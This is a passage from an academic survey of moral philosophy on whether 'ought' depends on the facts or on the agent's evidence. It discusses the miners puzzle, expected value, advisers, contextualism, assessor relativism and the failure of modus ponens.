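| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Let p be the probability that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A then saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p), and blocking neither saves 9 whatever p is. So blocking A is better than blocking neither only if p is above 0.9, and blocking B is better only if p is below 0.1. Between those values, the rescuers should leave both shafts open. Someone who has heard tapping and puts the chance of shaft A at 80 percent should still not block it, because that would save only eight miners on average.

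The calculation assumes that only the number of survivors matters. Kolodny and MacFarlane think a much weaker assumption would support the same conclusion, and that people with most other reasonable moral views would also leave both shafts open.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991, which Spelman (2017) quotes in full in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. A doctor, Jill, has to treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, uses figures from Michael Zimmerman: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one, −100 for death, and 0 for no treatment, which would leave John permanently incurable. At even odds, B and C each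 score 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, against 40 for drug A. If q is the probability that B is the cure, Jill should prescribe B only when 50q − 100(1 − q) is more than 40, which requires q to be above 14/15, or about 93 percent.

### Knowing that a better plan exists

The rescuers know before they decide that leaving both shafts open will save one fewer miner than the best plan would, whichever shaft the miners are in. Leaving both open can still be rational because, although the rescuers are certain that some other plan is better, they don't know which one. Blocking A is better if the miners are in A and far worse if they are in B. The man who paid the higher price for the same pour of gin was in a different position, because paying the lower price was better whatever the bottle contained.

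The rescuers would like to follow the plan "block the shaft the miners are in", which would save all ten, but they don't know which shaft to carry the sandbags to. Finding out would raise the expected number of survivors from nine to ten, so they should find out if there is time, and otherwise block neither shaft and save nine.

This case is harder for objectivists than the petrol case. Given all the facts, the best choice is to block whichever shaft holds the miners, so objectivists must say that the rescuers ought to do that and deny that they ought to block neither. Perspectivists can accept the ordinary verdict that the rescuers ought to block neither, because leaving both shafts open is the best plan given the rescuers' information.

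Cases in which the agent is mistaken tend to end in stalemate. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, Fox (2019) describes a doctor with decisive evidence that pill A is a cure and pill B is lethal, when the reverse is true. Objectivists say she ought to prescribe B, perspectivists say A, and Fox grants that both answers are intuitively appealing. An objectivist can add that this doctor is at least trying to prescribe the pill she ought to prescribe. But rescuers who leave both shafts open are not trying to do what objectivists think they ought to do, and hardly anyone thinks they should try. Smith reports that virtually everyone agrees about the safe drug, including the staunch objectivist Peter Graham. So objectivists have to explain why a conscientious person would knowingly choose something that, on their view, she ought not to do.

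Some simple forms of perspectivism fail here too. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) discusses the view that we ought to do what we believe is best, and the view that we ought to do what is probably best on our evidence. If "best" means best in fact, neither can be right about the rescuers, who believe on excellent evidence that leaving both shafts open is not best. Zimmerman holds that we ought to take the best bet, given our evidence and the values at stake, which correctly implies that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. Kiesewetter's own view, which counts only available reasons and so excluded the salmonella in Agnes's fish, implies this too, because the rescuers know that leaving the shafts open will save nine people and have no available reason to favour A over B.

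### Judging the choice afterwards

Suppose the rescuers block shaft A on a guess, and the miners turn out to be there. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) argues that the rescuers still ought not to have blocked it, because they exposed ten people to an irresponsible risk. On this view, they should feel guilty and bystanders should blame them, although everyone can be glad of the result. The claim that it is best if they block the right shaft is about what it would be good to have happen, like the claim that an earthquake ought not to have happened.

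Andrić compares the rescuers with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both. When Oedipus learns the truth, he judges his actions by the facts and concludes that he acted wrongly, whereas the rescuers later still judge theirs by what they knew at the time. Andrić does not explain this contrast and claims only that the miners case supports the perspectivist.

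Judgments made afterwards vary more than this suggests. In an example of Spelman's, Jill prescribes the safe drug, A, and later hears from a better-informed colleague that drug B would have cured John. She can truly say, "I guess that means I should have prescribed drug B." If "should" can depend on facts that Jill didn't have when she prescribed, observing that she should prescribe drug A isn't enough to refute objectivism. Spelman therefore asks about moral obligation instead. He thinks Jill would never say she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing drug A, and concludes that she had no moral obligation to prescribe drug B.

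Spelman's test avoids the ambiguity of "should", but an objectivist can reply that Jill refuses to confess to a violation because confessing sounds like accepting blame, and she has done nothing blameworthy. Spelman also argues that obligations depend on the agent's beliefs, and accepts that Hitler's order for genocide was therefore permissible if he believed it was best. The drug and miners cases don't support basing obligations on beliefs rather than evidence, since Jill and the rescuers believe exactly what their evidence supports.

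### Moore's defence

In his *Ethics* of 1912, the British philosopher G. E. Moore answered the complaint that people can't act on facts they don't have. As Kolodny and MacFarlane report it, he held that we can be justified in saying something false, provided there is a strong probability that it is true. We may therefore say that we ought to do something if it is very likely to be the best thing. Moore could excuse the drinker, who was 99 percent sure that the bottle held gin, as justified in thinking that he ought to drink, though in fact he ought not to.

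This defence cannot help the rescuers. There is no chance that leaving both shafts open is the best choice given all the facts. On Moore's view, they would therefore be justified in thinking that they ought not to leave the shafts open, and would have no justification for leaving them open, which everyone agrees they should do.

An objectivist might try a weaker rule, that we should do whatever is most likely to be best. At even odds, blocking A and blocking B each have a 50 percent chance of being best, and leaving both open has no chance. Rescuers who followed this rule would block one shaft and lose five miners on average instead of one. If the miners were 80 percent likely to be in shaft A, the rescuers would block it and lose two on average. The rule gives the right result only when the miners are more than 90 percent likely to be in one shaft, because it doesn't account for how bad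 a wrong guess would be.

Kolodny and MacFarlane think Moore's defence is doubtful even when the probability is high. When a driver comes to a blind intersection on a country road, there is almost certainly no car coming, so speeding through is almost certainly the best choice given the facts. She would still not be justified in saying that she ought to speed through. Suppose the chance of a car is 1 in 100, speeding through without a collision is worth +1, a collision is worth −10,000 and slowing down is worth 0. Speeding then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01. If the hazard is a mud puddle instead of a car, and hitting it is worth −10, the expected value of speeding is +0.89, and she may as well take the chance.

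### What a ranking leaves out

The two intersections have the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes, and differ only in the size of the possible loss. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that "from objective oughts we can glean only an ordinal utility scale". An ordinal scale puts outcomes in order. A cardinal scale also measures the distances between them, which an agent who has to take risks needs to know.

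A second mine shows this clearly. Everything is as before, except that leaving both shafts open would save only four miners.

| Plan | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both mines, if the miners are in A, blocking A is best, blocking neither is second and blocking B is worst. If they are in B, blocking A and blocking B swap places. An omniscient assessor who told the rescuers only how the plans ranked in each situation would therefore tell both teams the same thing. Yet the first team should leave both shafts open, and the second should block one. At even odds, the rational plan changes when the number saved by leaving both open falls below five.

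So probabilities and a list of what one objectively ought to do in each situation are not enough to work out what it is rational to do. An objectivist needs something more than a ranking to explain what the rescuers should do, though the argument leaves open whether "ought" sometimes depends on all the facts.

### How wrong a wrong choice is

Graham holds that some wrongs are more serious than others. Prescribing the safe drug is objectively wrong, since Jill could have cured John and this drug won't, but killing him would be a far more serious wrong. As Smith explains Graham's view, a conscientious doctor will commit the smaller wrong for certain rather than risk the larger one. Likewise, a conscientious rescuer will leave both shafts open, knowing that one miner will die, to avoid risking the deaths of all ten.

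If we measure how wrong a choice is by how far it falls short of the best one available, this reply gives the same results as expected value. Leaving both shafts open falls short by one miner for certain. Blocking a shaft falls short by nothing or by ten, so by five on average. The general formula for a plan p in an information state I is:

Expected shortfall(p | I) = Σ_w P_I(w) × [Best(w) − V(p, w)] = Σ_w P_I(w) × Best(w) − EV(p | I)

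Best(w) is the value of the best available plan in world w. The first sum on the right is the same for every plan, so the plan with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value. Other measures, such as one on which killing is worse than failing to save, could lead to different choices. But an objectivist can agree with a perspectivist about what to choose in every case and still disagree about which choices are wrong.

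In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham also answers the charge that objective moral theories are useless to people who lack information. Imagine someone who cares only about her own well-being and accepts hedonism, the theory that how well off she is depends only on her pleasures and pains. Hedonism is an objective theory because it makes her well-being independent of her evidence. She can still use it when she is uncertain, by applying a decision theory to the pleasures and pains in each possible outcome and choosing the option it ranks highest. Graham thinks a conscientious person can do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong. Someone might object that this person is then relying on decision theory as well as morality. Graham replies that people who accept subjective theories also have to supplement them with deductive reasoning.

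Other objectivists answer by separating what a person ought to do from what we may blame her for, a distinction that Moore made famous. In Graham's example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, but somebody has wired the switch to a bomb, which kills twenty people. Graham holds that Chen acts wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes a stranger's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks just like her own. He adds that Chen would have been blameworthy for refusing to flip the switch, since as far as she could tell, flipping it would only have helped Gomez.

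This distinction works well for Chen, whose ignorance excuses her, but less well for the rescuers. They know that leaving both shafts open is objectively wrong, so they can't claim they thought it was right. They are excused because every alternative was too risky, but that is also why they should leave the shafts open, so the standard for excusing them is also the standard for deciding what they should do.

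Smith questions where Graham gets that standard, since objectivism covers only the actual facts, not risk. In an earlier paper, Graham answered that Jill "ought" to prescribe the safe drug only in a pragmatic sense, relative to her goals. A devil might think, in the same sense, that he ought to cause a plague because it would hurt more people than an earthquake. Smith objects that we would say Jill morally ought to prescribe the safe drug even if she didn't care about acting morally. Graham later changed the relevant goals to those she ideally ought to have. Smith replies that this ideal is a moral one, so the "ought" is moral too.

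Smith's own theory has two tiers. The upper tier consists of principles about what is objectively right, and the lower tier of moral guides for people who are unsure what those principles require. These guides might include "do what will maximize expected value" or "do what is most likely to be objectively right". The miners case shows why it matters to rank the guides correctly, since at even odds someone who followed the second would gamble on a shaft.

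Many philosophers would say that "ought" has two senses, and that the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in but subjectively ought to block neither. Fox objects that someone who knows both facts still has to decide what to do, and needs a single answer. Graham agrees that a conscientious person asks only one question. In the miners case, at least, the subjective answer ends the rescuers' deliberation, because no one recommends that they try to follow the objective one by guessing where the miners are.

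In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that much disagreement remains. He agrees with Graham that a conscientious person's ultimate concern is objective and comes in degrees. He also thinks that what she subjectively ought to do should settle her deliberation, because it gives her the best prospect of achieving what matters. He suspects that objectivists stress the first point and perspectivists the second, but that nobody really denies either.

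Chappell rejects Graham's view that a conscientious person's ultimate concern is to avoid acting wrongly. Suppose that you will later be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you expect that you will wrongly help only a little. Then you learn that you may lose the first two options through no fault of your own. Losing them would save you from acting wrongly, since you would then be permitted to do nothing, but a conscientious person would not welcome the loss, because she cares about how much good gets done. The same seems true of the rescuers, who should worry about the ten miners' lives rather than their own moral record.

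### A hundred miners and a known "ought"

People who think the rescuers should leave both shafts open may still feel that the objective "ought" has a kind of authority. On this view, the rescuers rely on probabilities only because they don't know what they objectively ought to do, and if they knew, they should do it. Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the miners case undermines this idea too.

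In Muñoz and Spencer's version, 100 miners are in shaft A, but the rescuer thinks the two shafts equally likely. Blocking the right shaft saves all 100, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves 90. The case is usually taken to show that you can know that an option is objectively wrong even though you subjectively ought to take it. They focus on a principle that looks much safer, which they call Positive Link: if you know that you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it.

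They combine it with *upward monotonicity*, the principle that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do anything that doing it entails. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France.

1. The rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block shaft A or objectively ought to block shaft B.
2. Blocking A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking B.
3. By monotonicity, she therefore knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft.
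4. By Positive Link, she subjectively ought to block a shaft.

But she subjectively ought to block neither, so we have to reject one of the principles. Muñoz and Spencer keep monotonicity and reject Positive Link. They point out that someone who doesn't have to wear a tie or scarf doesn't have to wear a tie, as we would expect if duties carry over from specific acts to more general ones. They also think monotonicity holds here, even if it has exceptions elsewhere, because anyone who knew where the miners were would obviously say that the rescuer should block a shaft.

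The result is awkward for anyone who thinks that the objective "ought" is the ideal guide. The rescuer is certain that she objectively ought to block a shaft, and she could do so by picking one at random. But on average, 40 more miners would die than if she blocked neither.

Restricting Positive Link to fully specific options, such as blocking shaft A, would make it less useful. People rarely know which fully specific option they objectively ought to take, and the unrestricted principle sometimes gives useful guidance when the restricted one gives none. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's cases, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team doesn't know which. If the team tries the right cave first, it will save all 100 with snowmobiles and 90 without. If it tries the wrong one first, it will save 50 with snowmobiles and 40 without. The leader knows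 that she objectively ought to send snowmobiles, whichever cave the team tries first, and she should send them.

Muñoz and Spencer explain the difference in terms of value. Snowmobiles save ten more people whichever cave the team tries first, whereas blocking a shaft may save ten more or 90 fewer than blocking neither. On their account, knowing how much good an option does can guide a choice, while knowing only that one ought to take it may not. They admit that comparing values can also fail. Suppose that, judging by her record, the leader picks the wrong cave 90 percent of the time when she sends snowmobiles and only half the time when she doesn't. Sending them then saves 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers on average, against 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 without them, so she should leave the snowmobiles behind.

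Chappell rejects monotonicity instead. He argues that whether a person objectively ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if she did it. Suppose the rescuer would pick shaft B if she blocked a shaft at all. Blocking a shaft would then kill 100 people, so it isn't something she objectively ought to do, even though she objectively ought to block shaft A. Since she doesn't know which shaft she would pick, she doesn't know that she objectively ought to block one, and the puzzle doesn't arise.

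This view has a well-known precedent in Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate. It would be best if he agreed to review a book and then wrote the review, but if he agreed, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to agree and write, but ought not to agree. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the miners are different, because a rescuer who knew all the facts would block the right shaft. Chappell answers that the actual rescuer does not know all the facts, and that giving her the information would change her situation. The film-goer example in the previous section raised the same difficulty, since her fully informed self did not need to look up the times.

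Chappell's reply protects the authority of the objective "ought", but whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft now depends on which one she would happen to pick. She can no longer work it out from the layout of the mine. Muñoz and Spencer can say that, wherever the miners are, she ought to block a shaft, but they have to add that telling her so would be bad advice unless one could also tell her which shaft. Chappell suspects that the dispute is largely about terminology, and it makes little difference to the rescuer, because neither account would let her defend a random choice of shaft by pointing out that the best plan also involved blocking one.

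## An adviser who knows more than the agent

Kolodny and MacFarlane add an adviser who knows where the miners are. The agent, who has to decide for the rescuers, says, "I ought to leave both shafts open", since that guarantees that nine survive. The adviser replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A", because that will save all ten.

Neither the agent nor the adviser has made a mistake, since leaving both shafts open is the best plan given his information and blocking A is the best plan given hers. Yet she says "No", and he will take back what he said once he believes her. This makes it hard to say what they disagree about.

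Kolodny and MacFarlane's second dialogue shows that the adviser's knowledge of the facts can't fully explain why she is right. In it, the adviser has no idea where the miners are, but she knows more than the agent about how the water will behave. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, the first rush of water down shaft A will bring down a clay wall, which will seal A and flood B. If they sandbag A, the bags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. If they sandbag B, all the water will go into A. The table shows how many miners would survive.

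| Plan | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The agent again says that he ought to block neither shaft, to be sure of saving nine. The adviser again says, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and explains that doing so will guarantee nine.

Her "ought" is based on neither the agent's information nor all the facts. On the agent's information, leaving both shafts open is best. On all the facts, the best plan is to leave both open if the miners are in A and to block B if they are in B. She knows that blocking A, which she advises, is not best in either case. One miner may even die because of her advice, since if the miners are in A, the agent's original plan would have saved all ten, for a reason he didn't know. Her advice is still good, because his plan was just as likely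 to drown everyone.

### Two senses of "ought"

If what the agent ought to do depends only on what he knows when he speaks, the adviser's claim is false in both dialogues, even though she is giving the help one would want. Thomson, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, said that when someone asks for her moral advice, she doesn't only study what he believes.

One reply, which goes back to the philosopher H. A. Prichard, is that the adviser's statement becomes true because it gives the agent new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the agent's claim and the adviser's would then concern different bodies of evidence, so the adviser would have no reason to say "No". The reply also fails if the agent has good reason to think that the adviser is ill-informed or malicious. Her statement would then not help him work out where the miners are, but she would still believe, reasonably given what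 she knows, that he ought to block A.

Another reply relies on the subjective and objective senses of "ought" from the previous section. Stated exactly, they are:

- Subjective: S ought to carry out plan p if and only if p is the best plan available to S on S's information.
- Objective: S ought to carry out p if and only if p is the best plan available to S given all the facts.

In the first dialogue, the agent's claim is true in the subjective sense and the adviser's in the objective sense. But then her "No" does not contradict what he said. In the second dialogue, her claim is false in both senses. One could add a third sense, relative to her information, but another adviser with different information would need a fourth. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

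### Letting the context or the assessor supply the information

*Contextualism* avoids the profusion by giving "ought" a single meaning that picks out different information on different occasions, much as "here" picks out different places. On this view:

- "S ought to carry out p", said in context c, is true if and only if p is the best plan available to S on the information that is relevant in c.

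In the simplest version, the relevant information is the speaker's. Both speakers in each dialogue then say something true, but they still don't contradict each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare them to someone in Miami who says it is warm here and someone in Anchorage who answers that it isn't.

A more flexible contextualist can say that people in a conversation are talking about what is best on their pooled information. In both dialogues, the pooled information supports blocking A, so the agent's claim is false, the adviser's is true, and they really disagree. But advice can also come from people the agent never thought of. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happen to have heard sounds from shaft A. If they turned up, they could say "No" as appropriately as the expected adviser. To count every such correction as a disagreement,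 the contextualist has to include the information of any possible adviser. The rescuers could then never be confident that they ought to leave both shafts open, because for all they know, somebody has heard the miners.

Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer *assessor relativism*, on which the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information of whoever assesses it:

- "S ought to carry out p", said in context c1 and assessed from context c2, is true if and only if p is the best plan available to S on the information that is relevant in c2.

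The agent and the adviser now mean the same thing by the same words, and each assesses the claim by their own information. It makes no difference whether the agent expected an adviser. Once he has her information, he too assesses his earlier claim as false, which explains why he takes it back.

| Account | The agent's "I ought to block neither" | The adviser's "You ought to block A" | Do they contradict each other? |
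|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses | True in the subjective sense | First dialogue: true in the objective sense. Second dialogue: false in both senses | Not in the first dialogue |
| Contextualism, speaker's information | True | True | No |
| Contextualism, pooled information | False | True | Yes |
| Assessor relativism | True as he assesses it, false as she does | False as he assesses it before learning more, true as she does | Yes |

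### Giving up modus ponens

Kolodny and MacFarlane came to this view through a paradox. While deliberating, the rescuers would naturally accept the first three of these claims, and the fourth seems to follow:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

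But the rescuers ought to block neither. The argument relies on *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that this rule, which logicians usually treat as beyond question, is not valid in general for the ordinary English "if".

On their account, an if-clause temporarily adds a supposition to the information state. Let I be the rescuers' information, which leaves open where the miners are, and let I_A be what remains of I after ruling out shaft B. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true in I because blocking A is the best plan in I_A, where it saves ten. Suppose the miners really are in A. The rescuers don't know this, so their information is still I, and leaving both shafts open is still best. So the conditional and "the miners are in A" can both be true while "we ought to block A" is false.

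Keeping the rule would let us infer facts about the miners' location from claims about what the rescuers ought to do, which we cannot do. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that they ought to block A. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. It would follow that the miners are not in A, and the same reasoning would show that they are not in B.

The philosopher Vann McGee had already questioned modus ponens with an example that doesn't involve "ought". Two Republicans, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, ran in the 1980 US presidential election, so it was certain beforehand that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. A Republican did win. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Anderson had almost no chance of beating the Democrat, Jimmy Carter.

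Restricting the rule gives up less than it may seem, because the rule remains safe in two common situations. The first is when people already know that the if-clause is true. Once the adviser has convinced the rescuers that the miners are in A, they can infer that they ought to block A. The second is when the conclusion does not depend on anyone's information. If the miners have a jackhammer if they are in shaft A and a blowtorch if they are in shaft B, then they have one or the other. People can go wrong in using the rule when they merely suppose something and then draw a conclusion about what they ought to do.

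One could keep the rule by rejecting the first two claims and accepting only weaker ones, such as "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Kolodny and MacFarlane consider this a real loss, because the original claims seem perfectly acceptable to someone deciding what to do.

Giving up modus ponens doesn't commit anyone to relativism, since a contextualist can use the same account of "if". In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso (2025) offers a contextualist theory that also gives up the rule. Caso starts from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's standard theory, on which people ought to do whatever they do in the best of the possible worlds that fit the information. In the miners case, those are the worlds in which the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in. So on the standard theory the rescuers ought to block that shaft, which they can't decide to do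 because they don't know which shaft it is.

Caso divides the possible worlds into cells according to which plan the rescuers carry out, and the theory must then rank all the worlds in a cell equally. So a world in which the rescuers block A and save everyone can't rank above a world in which they block A and drown everyone. The worlds in which they leave both shafts open rank highest on the agent's information, while those in which they block A rank highest on the hydrologist's. Both speakers are right relative to their own information, so the theory doesn't need truth to vary with the assessor.

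Caso explains the rankings with expected values, but the formal definition adds up only the values of results that a plan guarantees. The two methods agree about both dialogues but disagree about the second mine in the previous section. There, the formal definition ranks leaving both shafts open, which guarantees four survivors, above blocking one, which guarantees none but saves five on average. Ranking the cells by expected value would fix this mismatch. Caso also leaves the evidence about disagreement and retraction for another occasion, so the charge that the speakers talk past each other still needs an answer.

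### Why the adviser can say "No"

Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, answer that charge. They imagine that a physicist unexpectedly arrives by helicopter and tells the agent that the miners are in A. A contextualist could say that the agent had been asking what he ought to do given the fullest information he could get before he had to act, rather than the information he already had. On this reading, his earlier claim about what he ought to do was false, but he made it responsibly because he had no reason to expect a physicist.

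But then it isn't clear how the physicist helped the agent answer his question. She made his claim false by speaking up, and if she had kept quiet, he would have had the right answer.

Björnsson and Finlay argue that relativists face the same puzzle. The agent wants to know what he ought to do relative to information he can use, but the physicist tells him what he ought to do relative to hers. He needn't be troubled that a claim is false relative to someone else's information. For example, the miners know which shaft they are in, and he knows that he ought to block that shaft relative to their information. But this doesn't help him, because he can't find out what they know.

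Their solution is that the agent cares about saving the miners, and about true "ought" claims only as a means to that. Better information helps him save more people, even if it changes which "ought" question he should be asking. So an adviser has to share his aims, but she doesn't have to answer the question he began with. This also explains why people with worse information usually keep quiet. Suppose the agent knows that the miners are in shaft A and a bystander doesn't. On her information, he ought to leave both shafts open, but she would be foolish to correct him.

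Björnsson and Finlay explain the physicist's "No" by pointing out that "yes" and "no" often respond to something other than what the speaker literally asserted. If someone says, "I was told that Sally stole the money", the natural reply is "Yes, that's true, she did", which is about Sally and not about what anyone was told. Similarly, people answer "I can't believe how healthy John looks" with "No, neither can I". When lives are at stake, the agent's claim matters because of the plan it supports, and the physicist's "No" rejects that plan. Björnsson and Finlay note that she would more naturally say "No, don't do that!" than "No, that's false!"

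This is convincing when the physicist is standing next to the agent. It is less convincing in another of their cases, where she watches him on closed-circuit television and can't communicate with him. She might still say, "No, he ought to block shaft A", though she can't be recommending anything to him. Björnsson and Finlay have to say that she is still endorsing or rejecting his decision, as she would if she could speak to him. That is plausible, since people shout at football matches on television, but the relativist's explanation is more direct.

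### Advice that makes itself true

Kiesewetter (2011) offers a perspectivist way to reconcile the agent and the adviser in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. He holds that both are asking what the agent ought to do, and that the single true answer depends on the evidence the agent will have when he acts, rather than the evidence he has when somebody makes the claim.

In the miners case, this means that the adviser's claim "You ought to block shaft A" is true, because the rescuers will know what she knows by the time they pick up the sandbags. The agent's claim that he ought to block neither was therefore false, and her "No" contradicts it. The same goes for the hydrologist. This resembles Prichard's reply, but here both claims are about the agent's evidence at a single time, so they can conflict.

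Kiesewetter applies the view to Jackson's doctor, Jill, who should prescribe the safe drug, A, as long as she can't tell whether B or C is the cure. If she knows that other people in the room can tell, it would be odd for her to say that she ought to prescribe A. She should say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do, which is what Kiesewetter's view implies.

The harder cases are those in which the information never gets through. Suppose an adviser knows that C is the cure.

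- If he is too far away for Jill to hear him, Kiesewetter thinks she ought to prescribe A. The adviser may regret this, but he should agree that anything else would be too risky for her.
- If Jill hears him but distrusts him for no good reason, she ought to prescribe C, because the evidence is available to her and she is ignoring it.
- If she has good reason to distrust him, she ought to prescribe A, and his advice is false.
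- If he keeps the information to himself and tells her, "You ought to prescribe A", what he says is true. It is also misleading, because it suggests that nobody could give her anything better to go on.

The last verdict is the hardest to accept, because the adviser makes his own statement true by withholding the cure. Kiesewetter can reply that the adviser is still acting badly, because on his own evidence he ought to tell Jill about the cure. But the puzzle about the physicist returns. If Jill will have the right answer whether or not the adviser speaks, he doesn't seem to help her find it by speaking.

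A similar problem arises when Jill does her own research. She might stay up the night before she has to prescribe a drug, reading medical journals to find out what she ought to do. But if that depends on whatever evidence she has in the morning, reading would help her no more than going to bed. Kiesewetter therefore revises the view so that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have then if, from now on, she looked for evidence as she ought to.

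If Jill's evidence tonight favours reading the journals, and they would reveal that C is the cure, then it is true tonight that she ought to prescribe C tomorrow. If she goes to bed and wakes up too late to find out, it is true in the morning that she ought to prescribe A. But suppose the journals contain nothing useful, only a former colleague knows the cure, and Jill has no way of suspecting this. Then the colleague's knowledge makes no difference to what Jill ought to prescribe, because she had no reason to call the colleague.

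The revision explains why Jill should look for evidence, but not why an adviser should volunteer it, since she may have had no duty to seek what he tells her. To explain that, Kiesewetter borrows Björnsson and Finlay's idea that agents care about more than true "ought" claims. Jill wants to cure her patient, and the adviser helps her do it. Kiesewetter had criticised Björnsson and Finlay for denying that advisers try to answer the agent's question. He can still say that the adviser gives Jill a true answer to her question, but he agrees that this isn't what makes the information helpful.

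### Facts that the agent cannot have together

Other perspectivists try to account for advice by counting every fact that the agent could learn, whether or not she learns it, so what an adviser could tell her is relevant even before the adviser speaks. Fassio calls this family of views "potential perspectivism" in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*. These views also give a sensible verdict on a case of Errol Lord's, in which a woman clearly tells her husband that he has to collect their son from school, but he is too absorbed in a magazine to take it in. They imply that he still ought to collect the boy.

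Fassio objects that someone may be able to learn either of two facts but not both. Combining the two mining dialogues shows why this matters. Suppose the miners are in A, the water will behave as the hydrologist expects, and the agent has time to phone only one adviser. If he calls the one who knows where the miners are, he will block A, because he still has the wrong idea about the water. If he calls the hydrologist, he will also block A, so nine miners survive either way. If he could speak to both, he would leave both shafts open and save all ten, because the two facts together support a different choice than either does alone.

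In Fassio's own example, the facts also conflict with each other. A doctor, Naoko, has just received two test results for a patient who is quickly getting worse. On its own, the first result decisively favours cure X, and the second decisively favours cure Y. Together they favour cure Z. Naoko can prescribe only one cure and has time to read only one result. Fassio asks what she ought to prescribe and finds problems with every answer a potential perspectivist might give.

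If she is required to prescribe Z, which is best on the two results together, she can comply only by guessing, yet perspectivists hold that what people ought to do should be able to guide them. She can't be required to prescribe both X and Y, because that is impossible. It also seems wrong to say that she may prescribe either one, since each result strongly favours one cure and so counts against the other.

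Fassio describes a realistic example of such a situation, which counts against a potential perspectivist who might deny that they arise. A paramedic is searching an ambulance for a bandage. A roll is in plain view, but in her hurry she hasn't noticed it. She could easily learn that it is there, which would be a reason to pick it up. She could also easily learn that she hasn't noticed a roll there, which would be a reason to search somewhere else. She can't know both facts at once, because if she knew that the roll was there, she would have noticed it.

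The remaining answer is that Naoko should start from what she already knows. If, given that knowledge, she should read one of the results, she may read either, and should then prescribe the cure it supports. Fassio admits that this verdict is intuitive. But it makes what she ought to do depend mostly on what she actually knows, which potential perspectivists wanted to avoid. On such a view, people could change what they ought to do by forgetting inconvenient evidence. It would also again be unclear why a better-informed adviser should speak up.

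Objectivists avoid the problem because they count all the facts, regardless of who can learn them. Some perspectivists avoid it too, by counting only what the agent already has in mind and can consider together. Fassio's case shows why anyone judging Naoko's plan by the evidence version should be careful with a list of things she could have found out. It may be fair to expect her to have found out any one of them, but still unfair to expect her to have prescribed Z.

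### Contradicting the agent or answering a different question

People who learn the facts after a decision often judge it differently from an adviser who knows them beforehand. Björnsson and Finlay imagine a debriefing after the agent has left both shafts open and saved nine miners. By then everyone knows that the miners were in A. It still seems right to say that he ought to have blocked neither shaft, and that anything else would have been irresponsible. If people always assessed "ought" claims by their own information, they would have to call that judgment false.

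People sometimes also judge by information they don't have. In another of Björnsson and Finlay's cases, an observer knows that the physicist has told the agent which shaft the miners are in, but didn't hear which one she named. On the observer's own information, leaving both shafts open is best. Yet the observer can reasonably think that the agent is wrong if he has concluded that he ought to leave both open.

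Relativists can accept both judgments by letting an assessor use someone else's information, and Björnsson and Finlay report that Kolodny and MacFarlane allow this. But then relativists also need an account of how people choose which information to use, probably one as complicated as the contextualist's. Björnsson and Finlay say the result is "perhaps" a stalemate and suggest that the two theories may differ mainly in terminology. On either theory, a judge can use the agent's information or her own, so her listeners can't tell from the word "ought" alone which she has used.

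Agreeing with a plan is different from agreeing with the reasoning behind it. Björnsson and Finlay also describe an agent who gets confused and concludes from his own limited information that he ought to block shaft A. The physicist, who knows that the miners are in it, can agree that he ought to block it and add that his reason for thinking so is a bad one. When she says "No" to the agent who reasoned well and wanted to leave both shafts open, she contradicts him about what to do, but not about whether leaving them open was the best plan given what he knew. To contradict him about that, she would have to find a mistake in his reasoning or evidence that he had overlooked, and she can't do either just by knowing where the miners are.

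## A poker hand judged after the cards are shown

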